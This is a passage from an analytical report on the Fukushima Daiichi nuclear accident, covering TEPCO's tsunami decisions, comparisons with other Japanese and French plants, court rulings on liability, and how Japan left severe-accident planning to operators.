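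The July decision follows the sequence closely. Muto and Yoshida started from the premise that a plant assessed with the JSCE method was safe. The staff had concentrated on a wall to keep the sea out completely because they assumed nothing less would satisfy the authorities and local communities. A wall costing tens of billions of yen needed a public justification, and TEPCO thought this required settled science. Doors or a generator uphill would have cost much less, but would have raised the awkward question of why the plant suddenly needed them. By keeping the JSCE method as the rule until the society reported, the two men made an accepted minimum the limit of what TEPCO would do.

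It is less certain that fear of the regulator drove them. In June 2012, TEPCO gave only technical reasons for referring the question to the JSCE, and these are enough to explain the referral. In its reform plan, TEPCO attributed the fear of excessive demands to its design division and to the company in general, without connecting it to either man. The fear better explains why TEPCO took no inexpensive interim measures and made no announcement while it waited.

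### How far to believe the second account

An admission against interest usually deserves extra weight because people seldom invent statements that damage themselves. TEPCO was telling the accident's victims that it might have prevented their losses, and it was contradicting a report it had published only months before.

The admission was easier to make than it seems, however, because TEPCO's new leaders were mostly admitting to their predecessors' mistakes. In the reform plan, TEPCO blamed many of the faults on its "former nuclear power management", which it defined as the president and the directors concerned with nuclear power before June 2012.

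TEPCO also wanted to run reactors again. None of its reactors was operating in March 2013, yet the plan included emergency staffing figures for Kashiwazaki-Kariwa with two and with seven units running. The plant's first unit to return to commercial operation, Unit 6, did so only in April 2026, according to CNA's *Japan restarts operations at world’s largest nuclear plant*. A company in that position has a reason to blame problems it can claim to have fixed. TEPCO attributed the accident to weak safety awareness, technical ability and dialogue, which better training and a reorganisation might improve. In the December diagram, the task force had already matched its proposed reforms to individual links in the chain.

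TEPCO's word was also worth checking against records because the company acknowledged in the plan that it might have given the Diet commission a false explanation about inspecting the fourth floor of the Unit 1 reactor building. Workers had seen water there, which made the commission suspect earthquake damage.

Hindsight affected the second account as well. Before the accident, TEPCO's yearly reviews had found no sign that its safety culture was declining. Afterwards, the task force took a five-stage scale of decline from an IAEA advisory group and found an example for every stage. The examples are out of chronological order, since the "collapse" at the end of the scale was a pair of scandals in 2002 and 2006, while the "denial" in the middle was the wait until 2008 for a tsunami calculation. The task force conceded that the scale was only a rough guide.

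A risk entry that TEPCO wrote before the accident is the best evidence for its second account. In November 2010 its Nuclear Power Risk Management Committee considered the risk of a "severe accident that exceeds design guideline events". The danger it recorded was that the NSC and NISA might start to regulate such accidents. TEPCO could then face demands for costly equipment, backfits to existing reactors and a revived lawsuit over a permit. The company-wide risk committee accepted the entry in February 2011, a month before the tsunami.

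## What other nuclear plants did about the same tsunami warnings

TEPCO's account of its own habits cannot show whether other operators shared them, but three other plants on the same coast can be compared with Fukushima Daiichi. Onagawa, Fukushima Daini and Tokai Daini had the same regulator, laws and JSCE method. The tsunami of 11 March 2011 reached all three, and none suffered core damage. The Diet commission visited all three, yet its chairman blamed Japanese culture in the National Diet of Japan summary.

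The heights below are in metres. Most come from the IAEA, and those for the ground at Tokai Daini come from Ibaraki Prefecture (2021). Heights for the first three plants are relative to local datums about 0.7 m below mean sea level in Tokyo Bay. Tokai Daini's are relative to mean sea level, so adding about 0.7 m makes them comparable.

| Plant and operator | Ground at main buildings | Ground at seawater pumps | Assumed tsunami, first permit | Assumed tsunami, March 2011 | Tsunami in 2011 |
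|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa (Tohoku Electric) | 14.8 | 14.8 | About 3 | 13.6 | 13.0–13.8 |
| Fukushima Daiichi (TEPCO) | 10 (Units 1–4), 13 (Units 5–6) | 4 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 13.1 |
| Fukushima Daini (TEPCO) | 12 | 4 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 9.1 |
| Tokai Daini (Japan Atomic Power) | 8 | 3 | None | 5.7 | 5.4 |

The assumed heights for March 2011 at the first three plants come from the JSCE method. It worked well at Onagawa, but at Fukushima Daiichi the wave was more than twice the estimate. Two operators could follow the method exactly and end up with very different protection, depending on the historical record off their part of the coast. Many large earthquakes had occurred off northern Japan, so Tohoku Electric's calculation included faults of magnitude 8.3 and 8.6 along the trench, while TEPCO's included none along the trench off Fukushima.

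### Onagawa: 3 m on record, 14.8 m of ground

Tohoku Electric, the utility for the region north of TEPCO's, applied for a permit for Onagawa's first reactor in May 1970. Its staff had searched old documents and interviewed people at a nearby beach, and they estimated the largest tsunami at about 3 m, no higher than TEPCO's figure for Fukushima Daiichi.

*Tsunami evaluation and countermeasures at Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant* (Sasagawa and Hirata, 2012), by two of the company's engineers, describes how the ground came to be so much higher. The company had compared possible levels and favoured about 15 m, but it wanted expert advice on tsunamis. In July 1968 it set up a committee of nine specialists in civil engineering, geophysics and related fields, chaired by Masashi Honma, an emeritus professor of Tokyo University. The specialists warned that an earthquake further south, like those of 869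 and 1611, might send a higher wave to Onagawa than the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933 had. They advised that high ground was effective protection and that about 15 m would be enough. The company set the ground at 14.8 m and the ground floors of the main buildings at 15.0 m.

The committee was discussing the Jogan earthquake of 869 about 40 years before TEPCO calculated a wave from it. Only one ancient document about the earthquake survives, and nobody then knew how high the tsunami had been. The specialists treated this uncertainty as a reason for a wide margin.

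*Onagawa nuke plant saved from tsunami by one man's strength, determination* (The Mainichi Daily News, 2012) gives a more dramatic account. Yanosuke Hirai was apparently the only person on the project who pushed for 14.8 m, while colleagues thought 12 m was enough and mocked his proposal as excessive. The newspaper described 14.8 m as the height of a breakwater, but it is the ground level of the site. A 2014 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also credited Hirai, Tohoku Electric's vice-president from 1960 to 1975, with creating a strong safety culture at the company.

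According to Sasagawa and Hirata, who do not mention Hirai, the company already preferred about 15 m before the committee met. Both versions may be partly true, since a determined vice-president could have been behind the company's preference. Both appeared after the plant had survived, when the newspaper had reason to celebrate a hero and the company had reason to defend its record. The committee's role is better documented than Hirai's.

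Tohoku Electric kept checking its tsunami estimates for Onagawa. When it planned a second reactor there in the 1980s, its employees looked for sand left by the Jogan tsunami on the Sendai Plain, about 20 years before TEPCO looked for it near its own plants. They estimated that the water was 2.5 to 3 m high on the plain and reached about 3 km inland. They judged that the 1611 tsunami was larger at Onagawa, and their simulation of it gave a height of 9.1 m. The company then protected the slope below the plant with concrete up to 9.7 m. In 2002 the JSCE method raised the estimate to 13.6 m, and the company made no changes to the site because the ground was already higher.

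In *Tsunami PRA for Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant Unit 2* (2024), three other Tohoku Electric employees, Yokoyama, Nakagawa and Kanno, attributed the plant's survival to this habit of updating. But the ground was already high enough that it did not need to be raised when the tsunami estimate more than quadrupled between 1970 and 2002, so most of the credit belongs to the original choice of height. That choice was also easier than the one TEPCO faced in 2008, because raising a site at the design stage costs far less than protecting a running plant. Onagawa therefore gives little idea of what Tohoku Electric would have done if a calculation had put water above its ground level.

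The 2011 earthquake lowered the ground at Onagawa by about 1 m, and the tide gauge then recorded a wave of about 13 m. That left the site roughly 0.8 m above the water, though the highest watermarks suggest there was almost no margin. If Tohoku Electric had built the plant at 12 m, the water around the buildings would have been about 2 m deep.

Water still came up through Unit 2's seawater channel and flooded part of the third basement floor of the reactor building, but it did not reach the equipment needed for safety. The earthquake had cut four of the plant's five outside power lines, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulatory approval for Onagawa 2 restart*, and the fifth was enough to cool all three reactors. When the sea later drew back below the intakes for several minutes, the cooling pumps kept running because the plant's channels held about 40 minutes' supply of seawater. The Mainichi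 Daily News also credited Hirai with this design, but Yokoyama and colleagues listed the weir that holds the water back among the measures for Unit 2, which came after his time as vice-president.

### Tokai Daini: a wall finished six months before the wave

Tokai Daini is a closer comparison with Fukushima Daiichi, because its operator, the Japan Atomic Power Company, had to improve a plant that was already running. The plant's single large reactor began operating in 1978 in Ibaraki Prefecture, south of Fukushima. The company had put the seawater pumps in pits at 3 m, behind a wall 4.9 m high. In 2002 the JSCE method gave a tsunami height of 4.88 m, so the wall was just high enough by the accepted standard.

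After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, Ibaraki Prefecture mapped the areas of its coast that a tsunami might flood, and it published the map in October 2007. The earthquake assumed for the map would produce a 5.72 m wave at Tokai Daini. In response, Japan Atomic Power built a second, higher wall of 6.1 m outside the first and finished it in September 2010.

On 11 March the earthquake cut all outside power to the plant, and its three emergency diesel generators started. The tsunami reached 5.4 m, half a metre above the old wall. The new wall kept most of the water out, but workers had not finished sealing the north side, and seawater got into the pump pit there. According to Ibaraki Prefecture, about four and a half hours after the earthquake the water flooded the motor of a pump that cooled one of the generators, and that generator stopped.

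The other two generators kept running. Pumps kept water over the reactor core, and one of the plant's two heat-removal systems ran from 16:40 on 11 March until early on 15 March, according to Japan Atomic Power Company's *Response Assuming a Tsunami of 6.1 to 8 m on 11 March 2011* (2011). The reactor reached cold shutdown on 15 March. With only the old wall, the tsunami could have stopped all three generators while the grid was down, as it did the generators at Fukushima Daiichi's first four units.

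Japan Atomic Power had therefore gone beyond the accepted method, and nothing in the rules prevented it. NISA had not asked for the new wall or for the high ground at Onagawa. The JSCE method set no upper limit on what an operator could build, so waiting for the society was TEPCO's own choice.

It is less clear that Japan Atomic Power was more cautious than TEPCO. The Ibaraki scenario gave only 4.7 m at TEPCO's plants, so it required work at Tokai Daini but not at Fukushima. Japan Atomic Power was also responding to a map that a government body had published, and its response was a modest wall around some pumps. Nobody knows how it would have responded to an unpublished result like TEPCO's 15.7 m, which seemed to call for a far larger wall. Yuichi Kaido, a lawyer for the accident's victims, argued in 2019 that the measures at Tokai Daini also took the long-term evaluation into account, a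 claim that mattered in the trials.

Japan Atomic Power completed its wall 35 months after the map was published. If TEPCO had started a similar job in July 2008 and worked at the same pace, it would have finished in June 2011, three months after the tsunami. This complicates criticism of TEPCO, although Japan Atomic Power had no reason to think it needed to hurry.

### Fukushima Daini and the part of luck

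TEPCO also owned Fukushima Daini, about 12 km south of Fukushima Daiichi, and planned its protection no better. In 2002 it made buildings at Daini watertight against the JSCE height of 5.2 m. In 2008 the calculation that gave a tsunami height of 15.7 m at Daiichi gave 15.5 m at the southern end of Daini, where the ground is at 12 m, and 7.2 to 8.2 m in front of the reactors. TEPCO took no interim measures at Daini either.

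That calculation came close to what happened at Daini. The sea reached 9.1 m at the shore in 2011, and water ran up to 14.5 m in places, according to the IAEA. On the low ground by the sea, TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daini Nuclear Power Station* put the flooding at 6.5 to 7 m, well above the level the buildings there could keep out. The wave knocked out heat removal at Units 1, 2 and 4. It also ran up a road beside Unit 1 and badly flooded that unit.

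But Daini still had power from outside. TEPCO later gave this as the main reason its staff could cool the reactors, and called it fortunate that the ground was high and the wave lower than at Daiichi. The staff fed water to the reactors with systems that do not need seawater pumps, while workers replaced flooded pump motors and laid temporary cables. All four reactors reached cold shutdown.

TEPCO ran both Daini and Daiichi under the same policy, so company culture cannot explain why Daini escaped and Daiichi did not. TEPCO's staff at Daini also coped well, which weakens the contrast the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists drew between Tohoku Electric's composed emergency team at Onagawa and TEPCO's. The teams at Daini and Onagawa both had working instruments and a line to the grid, and a team without these will look less composed, whatever its training.

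Later estimates suggest that the other two plants also escaped narrowly. According to Ibaraki Prefecture, Tokai Daini's design tsunami is now 17.1 m, three times the 5.72 m of 2007. In December 2011 its operator was already working out how the plant would have coped with a wave of 6.1 to 8 m, which would have come over the new wall. At Onagawa the assumed wave is now 23.1 m, and Tohoku Electric has built a 29 m sea wall on a site that its advisers once considered high enough at 15 m. Both companies had protected their plants better than the record strictly required, but a larger wave of the kind engineers now plan for would have flooded both.

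### Floods and low plants in other countries

Operators outside Japan had also underestimated flooding. On the evening of 27 December 1999, a storm and a rising tide pushed the Gironde estuary over the protective wall of Le Blayais, a plant with four reactors in south-west France. Engineers had designed the wall for water up to 5 m. The flood entered Units 1 and 2 and submerged pumps and electrical equipment. Units 1 and 3 lost one of their two outside power supplies, while Units 2 and 4 lost both and ran on diesel generators. No reactor core was damaged.

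The operator, Électricité de France (EDF), had already planned to raise the wall but had postponed the work. After the flood it raised the wall, sealed rooms that held safety equipment, and reassessed the flood risk at all its nuclear plants, allowing for several causes of high water at once. EDF's delay before the storm resembles TEPCO's, so the fault was not unique to Japan. But EDF could learn from a flood that its own plant had survived, while TEPCO had only heard about a flood at another company's plant.

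The broadest comparison is by Lipscy, Kushida and Incerti (2013), in *The Fukushima disaster and Japan's nuclear plant vulnerability in comparative perspective*. They found that plant elevation, sea wall height, and the location and working condition of backup generators mattered most early in the crisis at the plants the 2011 tsunami reached. They then collected these facts for 89 coastal plants around the world, along with the heights of past tsunamis and floods nearby. Japanese plants were relatively unprotected by international standards, although their protection varied considerably. The oldest plants and those of the largest utilities seemed to be the worst protected.

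Judging a site by past flood heights can make it look safer than it is where the record is short, as it was off Fukushima. The study's finding about large utilities fits the Diet commission's picture of powerful companies that kept strict rules away. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the largest companies built first, when engineers had little more than tide gauges and old catalogues. Fukushima Daiichi was both old and TEPCO's, so its case doesn't show which explanation is right. TEPCO's own choices give some support to age. It put Daini, which it planned in the 1970s, 2 m higher than Daiichi's first four units, although it assumed the same 3.1 m wave for the first reactor at each plant. But Tokai Daini, which was also designed in the 1970s and isn't TEPCO's, stands lower than either.

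## What the courts decided about following the accepted standard

Operators could build more protection than the JSCE method called for, as Onagawa and Tokai Daini show. Japanese courts had to decide whether the law had required anyone to do so. The question arose in a criminal trial of former TEPCO executives, a suit by TEPCO's shareholders against former directors, and evacuees' claims against the state. Both sides could challenge the evidence, so the rulings are a stricter test of the record than the inquiries were.

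All the cases raised the question of whether someone in the defendant's position could have foreseen a tsunami above the 10 m ground. The answer depended mostly on whether the 2002 long-term evaluation was a strong enough warning when the JSCE method included no such tsunami source.

| Court and date | Case | Was the evaluation a strong enough warning? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo District Court, 19 September 2019 | Criminal | No | Three executives acquitted |
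| Supreme Court, 17 June 2022 | State liability | Not decided | State not liable |
| Tokyo District Court, 13 July 2022 | Shareholders | Yes | Four executives to pay ¥13.3 trillion |
| Tokyo High Court, 18 January 2023 | Criminal | No | Acquittals upheld |
| Supreme Court, 5 March 2025 | Criminal | No | Acquittals upheld |
| Tokyo High Court, 6 June 2025 | Shareholders | No | Award cancelled |

### The criminal trial

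Public prosecutors decided not to charge anyone. A citizens' panel that can overrule them voted for a trial, and lawyers appointed to act as prosecutors filed the indictment in February 2016, according to The Japan Times (2025). They charged Tsunehisa Katsumata, TEPCO's former chairman, and two former vice-presidents, Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto, with professional negligence. The case concerned 13 injuries and the deaths of 44 hospital patients and care-home residents during long evacuations. TEPCO was not a defendant, because in Japan only individuals can commit this offence.

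The Tokyo High Court set out the charge in its 2023 judgment. Under the charge, the executives had a duty to protect the reactors against natural events that they could anticipate, and they could have foreseen a wave above the 10 m ground level that would flood the turbine buildings, cut the power and damage the cores. They were accused of carelessly keeping the plant running without taking protective measures.

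The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019. It doubted that the long-term evaluation was "objectively reliable", according to *News Watch*, published by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, which campaigns against nuclear power. The court noted that the evaluation offered little specific evidence about the sea floor off Fukushima, that specialists disagreed with it, and that the bodies planning coastal defences had not adopted it.

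The court made the case harder to prove by treating a reactor shutdown as the one reliable way to avoid the accident, because it could not be sure that a wall or watertight doors would have been ready by March 2011. It then decided that the warning was not strong enough to oblige executives to shut down a plant that supplied electricity to the public. The judges added that the safety regulations of the time did not presuppose absolute safety.

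The High Court upheld the acquittals in 2023. In 2025 the Supreme Court found that the appointed lawyers had raised no valid ground for a final appeal, but it reviewed the case on its own initiative. It held that the long-term evaluation was not information that would have made the executives recognise a realistic possibility of a tsunami higher than the 10 m ground level. Katsumata had died in October 2024, so the decision covered only Takekuro and Muto. Their acquittals became final on 11 March 2025.

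Masahide Maeda, an emeritus professor of criminal law at Tokyo Metropolitan University, called the case borderline in his 2023 commentary on the appeal, but found the outcome predictable in his commentary on the 2025 decision. He explained that Japanese courts weigh whether a danger could be foreseen and whether it could be avoided together, according to the facts of each case, rather than as separate tests. He listed the value of the activity that caused the harm among the factors that limit punishment. This helps explain why the courts required such a strong warning before recognizing a duty to halt a power station.

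CNIC objected that the court had ignored the defendants' part in delaying and rejecting protective measures. According to CNIC, employees had asked for these measures and TEPCO's executive committee had approved them. If so, the executives knew that their own staff took the danger seriously, but this would not have settled the court's question of how reliable the scientific warning was.

### The shareholders' suit

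In a shareholders' derivative suit, shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. The legal question was whether the directors had breached their duty of care to TEPCO, which did not directly involve the victims of the accident.

In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered Katsumata, Takekuro, Muto and the former president Masataka Shimizu to pay ¥13.3 trillion between them. The award was probably the largest ever in a Japanese civil suit, according to AFP's *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (2025). The shareholders had claimed ¥22 trillion, which Maeda mistakenly gave as the amount awarded.

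The court considered the long-term evaluation scientifically reliable enough that directors had to respond to it. It accepted that Muto could reasonably refer the question to the JSCE in 2008, but held that he breached his duty by ordering no interim protection while the society studied it. The court found that TEPCO could have made the main buildings and the rooms with vital equipment watertight in time, and that this would probably have prevented the disaster.

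This court set out stricter duties for an operator than any of the others did. The judges held that a nuclear operator has a duty to society to use the latest scientific and technical knowledge to prevent a severe accident, however unlikely, because an accident could lead to the collapse of the country. They also found that the four former executives had "fundamentally lacked an awareness of the need for safety", as quoted in The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). In *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, the legal scholar Yoichiro Hamabe described the duty to prevent accidents as a heightened duty of care. It is close to the nuclear principle of prime responsibility, except that the court applied it to individual directors.

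The Tokyo High Court reversed the decision in June 2025. Its presiding judge, Toshikazu Kino, held that the directors could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). The court did not consider the long-term evaluation "pressing data" that called for immediate safety measures, in the words of MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). It also dismissed the shareholders' appeal, which raised their claim to ¥23.4 trillion and again sought to hold a fifth former director liable.

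The two courts disagreed about how strong a warning must be before directors have to act on it. The district court considered a credible report from a government body enough to require at least inexpensive precautions, while the High Court required a more urgent warning. The High Court's approach protects directors from having to respond to every alarming hypothesis, but it also gives them little legal reason to act on a danger that is serious but uncertain, as most rare natural hazards appear to be beforehand.

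The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, which had not ruled when Hamabe wrote later in 2025. In 2026, *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*, a review by nippon.com, still listed the High Court's reversal as the latest step.

### The state's liability

Evacuees sued the state as well as TEPCO. They argued that the economy minister should have used powers under the Electricity Business Act to make TEPCO protect the plant. Under the State Redress Act, the state is liable if an official unlawfully fails to use such a power and the failure causes harm.

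Fourteen lower-court rulings had split evenly by early 2021, according to the International Bar Association's *Courts order Japanese government to pay damages for historic nuclear disaster*. The first four cases to reach the Supreme Court came from Fukushima, Gunma, Chiba and Ehime, and the state had won only the Gunma case on appeal.

The Gunma judgment compares the evaluation with the JSCE method most directly. In January 2021 the Tokyo High Court held that the state could not have foreseen the tsunami from the evaluation, because it was inconsistent with findings the JSCE had published the same year as the evaluation (Jiji Press, *Tokyo High Court Denies State Responsibility over N-Disaster*, 2021). The court also found that neither a sea wall nor watertight doors would have prevented the accident, because the real wave was so different from the one TEPCO had calculated.

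The comparison is weakened because the evaluation contradicted the JSCE committee's treatment of the sea floor off Fukushima. This shows that experts disagreed, but it is not a reason to prefer the committee's view.

In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled for the state by three votes to one without deciding whether the tsunami was foreseeable. It assumed for the sake of argument that the minister had ordered TEPCO to act on the long-term evaluation, and asked what would have followed:

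1. Before 2011, Japanese plants protected themselves against a tsunami above ground level mainly by building sea walls to keep the site dry.
2. TEPCO would therefore probably have built a wall to stop the wave it had calculated in 2008.
3. The 2011 tsunami also came over the east side of the site, where the calculation had shown no flooding. The calculation put the water around the main buildings at about 2.6 m deep or less, but in 2011 it was up to about 5.5 m deep.
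4. Even with some margin, such a wall would probably have let in enough water to cause a similar accident.

The third step is well supported, but the first is more open to criticism because the majority used the industry's normal practice to predict what an order would have achieved. Since nobody had required watertight doors before 2011, it assumed that an order would not have produced them. The lack of a second layer of protection at plants thus helped the state show that regulation would have made no difference.

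Justice Mamoru Miura, a former public prosecutor, dissented. He considered the evaluation credible enough to oblige the minister to act, and thought an order should have covered watertight doors as well as a wall, because a wall takes years to build. According to a paraphrase by the trade union federation Zenroren (2022), he said the accident would very probably not have happened if NISA and TEPCO had considered the matter in earnest. Stars and Stripes (2022) reports that he also read the Electricity Business Act as allowing the minister to order an operator to meet the technical standards if a tsunami might damage its plant. This reading does not fit easily with the usual account that NISA lacked the legal power to order improvements at existing plants. The majority did not need to settle whether the minister had that power.

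Shinsuke Toyonaga, a lawyer who specialises in nuclear cases, told the same newspaper that the top court should have given a unified view of the long-term evaluation. Because it did not, the criminal and shareholder courts had no guidance on the main scientific question. The ruling did let later courts dismiss claims against the state without answering that question. In January 2024, for example, the Tokyo High Court decided that an order would not have prevented the accident whether or not the tsunami was foreseeable, according to a Justice Ministry summary. The court considered the Jogan earthquake separately and held that nobody could have foreseen from it a wave above the site's ground level. TEPCO's own calculations from the Jogan models, which gave a wave of about 9 m, are consistent with that.

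Courts continued to hold TEPCO liable but not the state in 2026. On 22 January the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine evacuee suits in which the high courts had ordered TEPCO to pay and cleared the state. On 2 September the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay about ¥90 million in a case where 221 evacuees had claimed ¥2.9 billion. It held that the accident would have been hard to avoid even if the state had regulated TEPCO, according to Xinhua's *Japanese Court Orders TEPCO to Compensate Fukushima Evacuees* (2026). On 28 October the Tokyo District Court ordered TEPCO to pay 212 people a little over ¥63 million, or about ¥300,000 each, and dismissed the claims against the state, according to Caixin's *Fifteen Years after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident, TEPCO Is Again Ordered to Pay* (2026).

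### Why the judges disagreed

The cases differ most obviously in their standard of proof. A criminal court must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt. Japanese civil courts require a high degree of probability, a lower standard than the criminal one but higher than the "more likely than not" test of English and American courts. A judge could therefore find the tsunami foreseeable in a civil case and still acquit the same people of a crime, so the 2022 award and the 2023 acquittals could be consistent.

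But the standard of proof cannot explain the whole disagreement. The two shareholder courts applied the same civil standard to the same directors and reached opposite results. The high courts that heard the evacuees' claims against the state also applied the civil standard and disagreed with one another.

The safety measure each court considered better explains why their rulings differed. The 2019 criminal court asked whether the warning justified shutting down the plant, while the 2022 shareholder court asked whether it justified waterproofing a few rooms. Shutting down a large power station is costly and disruptive, so a court will want strong evidence of danger before it says that executives had to do it. Installing a watertight door disrupts very little. Both courts could be right, since the same science may be too weak to require a shutdown but strong enough to require waterproofing.

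The choice of measure also affected causation. Shutting down the reactors would certainly have reduced the danger, because they give off much less heat after months offline, but it was hard to show that anyone had a duty to order a shutdown. A duty to fit doors was easier to argue for, though it was harder to prove that the doors would have held. The sea wall was the worst option for the plaintiffs in the case against the state.

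Kaido, who also represented the shareholders, sees an inconsistency in the criminal court's assessment. In an October 2022 presentation he listed seven civil judgments that had found TEPCO at fault, from the Fukushima District Court's in October 2017 to the Takamatsu High Court's in September 2021. He said they rested on the same evidence as the criminal trial. That can't be entirely correct, because three of them came before the trial ended. Still, the list shows that many judges applying civil rules thought TEPCO's conduct blameworthy.

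### How far compliance protected anyone

None of these courts held that an operator is safe from liability once it has followed an accepted method. The JSCE method helped the defendants indirectly, as evidence of what experts and officials accepted at the time, which made the long-term evaluation look like a minority opinion.

This reasoning can become circular. If judges weigh a warning by how many institutions have adopted it, an industry that helps write the standard, and whose regulator accepts that standard without checking it, also affects how foreseeable a danger will later look in court. This can happen without any defendant planning it. But the Central Disaster Management Council also left the source out, for its own reasons, and its decision is better evidence than the industry's standard that the evaluation had not won general acceptance.

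Compliance did not protect TEPCO itself from the evacuees' claims. Article 3(1) of the nuclear compensation act makes an operator pay for the damage whether or not it was at fault. The Supreme Court made TEPCO's liability final in March 2022, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF). In April 2024 the Tokyo High Court raised the compensation that TEPCO owed one group of evacuees under Article 3(1). Kino was on that bench and on the one that cleared TEPCO's directors 14 months later. The two rulings are consistent because the shareholders had to prove fault and the evacuees did not.

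A recent case about another utility suggests that compliance may count for more when directors are defending a decision they have not yet carried out. Shareholders of Hokuriku Electric asked the Toyama District Court to stop the company from restarting its Shika reactors after the 2024 earthquake, arguing that the directors were breaching their duty of care. The company replied that it was complying with a review by the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which had taken the earthquake into account. Judge Toshichika Yaguchi rejected the request, saying that no breach would normally arise if a company decided to restart after experts had examined safety, according to Japan Today's *Court rejects shareholders' bid to halt planned restart of Shika reactors*.

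The same argument would have been weaker for TEPCO's directors in 2008, because NISA had not seen the 15.7 m result. At Shika, the regulator itself is reviewing a particular plant with new evidence. A rule protecting directors who rely on an expert review is reasonable when the experts have the same information as the directors.

### Acquittal and prime responsibility

No court in these cases ruled on whether TEPCO had fulfilled its prime responsibility for safety. The criminal courts judged three people, the shareholder courts judged what directors owed the company, and the Supreme Court in 2022 judged the state. TEPCO was the defendant in the evacuees' suits, but it was liable regardless of fault. The judgments on Kaido's list come closest to such a ruling. Judges can award more for distress when a defendant has behaved badly, so some still examined the company's conduct.

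The legal tests are also narrower than the principle. After an accident, a court asks whether a particular measure would very probably have prevented it, but an operator has to decide beforehand, when a measure can be worth taking even if it might fail.

Suppose watertight doors had only an even chance of saving the reactors. A court that requires a high probability must reject a claim based on them. An engineer in 2008 would instead have counted half their benefit. Take the yearly chance of core damage of 1 in 3,200 from the worked example based on the evaluation's figures. Using the ¥13.3 trillion that the district court awarded as TEPCO's loss, the doors are worth

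*¥13.3 trillion × 1/3,200 × 1/2 ≈ ¥2.1 billion a year*

At ¥1 billion per reactor, doors for all six units would pay for themselves in about three years. The probabilities and the price are invented, but the loss figure is probably too low because it covers only the company's own costs from the accident. With numbers like these, an operator that left out the doors would have neglected its duty to weigh the risk, but its executives could still win in court on both foreseeability and causation.

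The criminal courts acquitted the executives after hearing the evidence at length and finding that the warning did not establish a realistic possibility of disaster. This makes it harder to claim that the executives knew one was coming. But the acquittals don't show that the JSCE method was an adequate basis for running the plant, and the Supreme Court did not say that it was.

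## Safety measures left to Japanese operators, before and after 2011

The Japanese government relied on the principle that operators have prime responsibility for safety, but did little to back it up. For almost 20 years it let them decide how to prepare for severe accidents, and in March 2011 their preparations were of little use.

### Severe accidents as a voluntary matter

In 1991 an NSC panel concluded that operators should plan and carry out accident management themselves, and that regulators need not control the details. Accident management is what staff do once an accident exceeds the design basis. In Japan it mostly meant using equipment already on site for jobs it was not built for, such as pumping fire-fighting water into a reactor. The NSC adopted the panel's conclusion as policy in May 1992.

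There was a reasonable case for leaving some safety measures to operators, because plants differ, staff in an emergency need freedom to improvise, and the operator knows its own plant best.

The Diet commission called the resulting measures practically ineffective. It found that the backup equipment for severe accidents would give way under less force than the ordinary safety equipment, which had to meet regulated requirements. In April 2010 NISA and its technical support body, JNES, noted that nobody required the backup equipment to withstand earthquakes and that it might not work after one.

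The operators' plans also covered only accidents that began inside the plant, such as a failed pump or a control room error. In 1992 this was partly excusable because Japan had no established method for calculating the risk from earthquakes and other external events. Shunsuke Kondo, a Tokyo University engineer who chaired several of the expert panels, told the government's Investigation Committee that he had meant to add external events in the second round of ten-yearly safety reviews. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan published a method for earthquakes in March 2007, but TEPCO still did not extend its accident management to external events, according to *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*.

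Meanwhile, a scandal had weakened the government's checks. In August 2002 NISA revealed that TEPCO had falsified inspection records, and the next year it made the ten-yearly reviews compulsory. But it also stopped receiving the operators' risk studies and no longer asked experts to comment on them. From then on its inspectors mainly confirmed that operators had a review procedure and followed it.

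In October 2008 the NSC asked outside experts about the severe accident plans for Tomari 3, a new reactor owned by Hokkaido Electric. The experts wanted the government to write guides for such plans and wanted the plans to cover large earthquakes. The group met once. Atsuyuki Suzuki, who chaired the NSC, later explained that nobody was planning more new reactors at the time and that the commission was busy with the seismic backcheck.

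### Thirty minutes without power

A station blackout is the loss of power from both the grid and the plant's emergency generators. The NSC's design guide required a plant to cope with one for about 30 minutes. From 1988, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required between two and eight hours, depending on the plant's design.

TEPCO did more than the Japanese guide required. With the manufacturers Toshiba and Hitachi, it studied reactors like those at Fukushima Daiichi and found that they could last about eight hours on batteries. It added this to its emergency procedures in August 1990.

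An NSC working group then considered whether 30 minutes was enough, and in June 1993 reported that Japanese plants were safe. Before the report came out, officials had asked the operators in a questionnaire to explain why a blackout of about 30 minutes was no problem "currently and in the future". Kansai Electric replied that it could not firmly establish a basis for the figure. TEPCO replied that the figure was acceptable as long as margins did not shrink. The report's reasoning, which closely resembled TEPCO's, was that the grid and the diesel generators were very reliable and that the plants could actually last at least five hours in a blackout.

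The Investigation Committee traced the request to an office that it took to be part of the Science and Technology Agency, then the NSC's secretariat. The request predated NISA, which was created in 2001. The Committee called the request inappropriate for a regulator, but did not rule out that the working group had reached its own judgement and used TEPCO's answer only for reference.

The reasoning was wrong because it treated the failures as separate accidents. The American rule took account of storms that could cut a plant's power, although not earthquakes or floods. The Japanese working group did not discuss external causes at all. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a plant loses the grid once in 20 years and has two generators, each of which fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, the yearly chance of a blackout is

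*1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 20 million*

If, once in 10,000 years, an earthquake cuts the grid and its tsunami floods both generators, the yearly chance of a blackout rises to about 1 in 10,000, which is 2,000 times higher than without such events. More reliable generators would hardly reduce it.

TEPCO's eight hours also depended on the batteries, which the tsunami knocked out at three of the units.

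### The American security order

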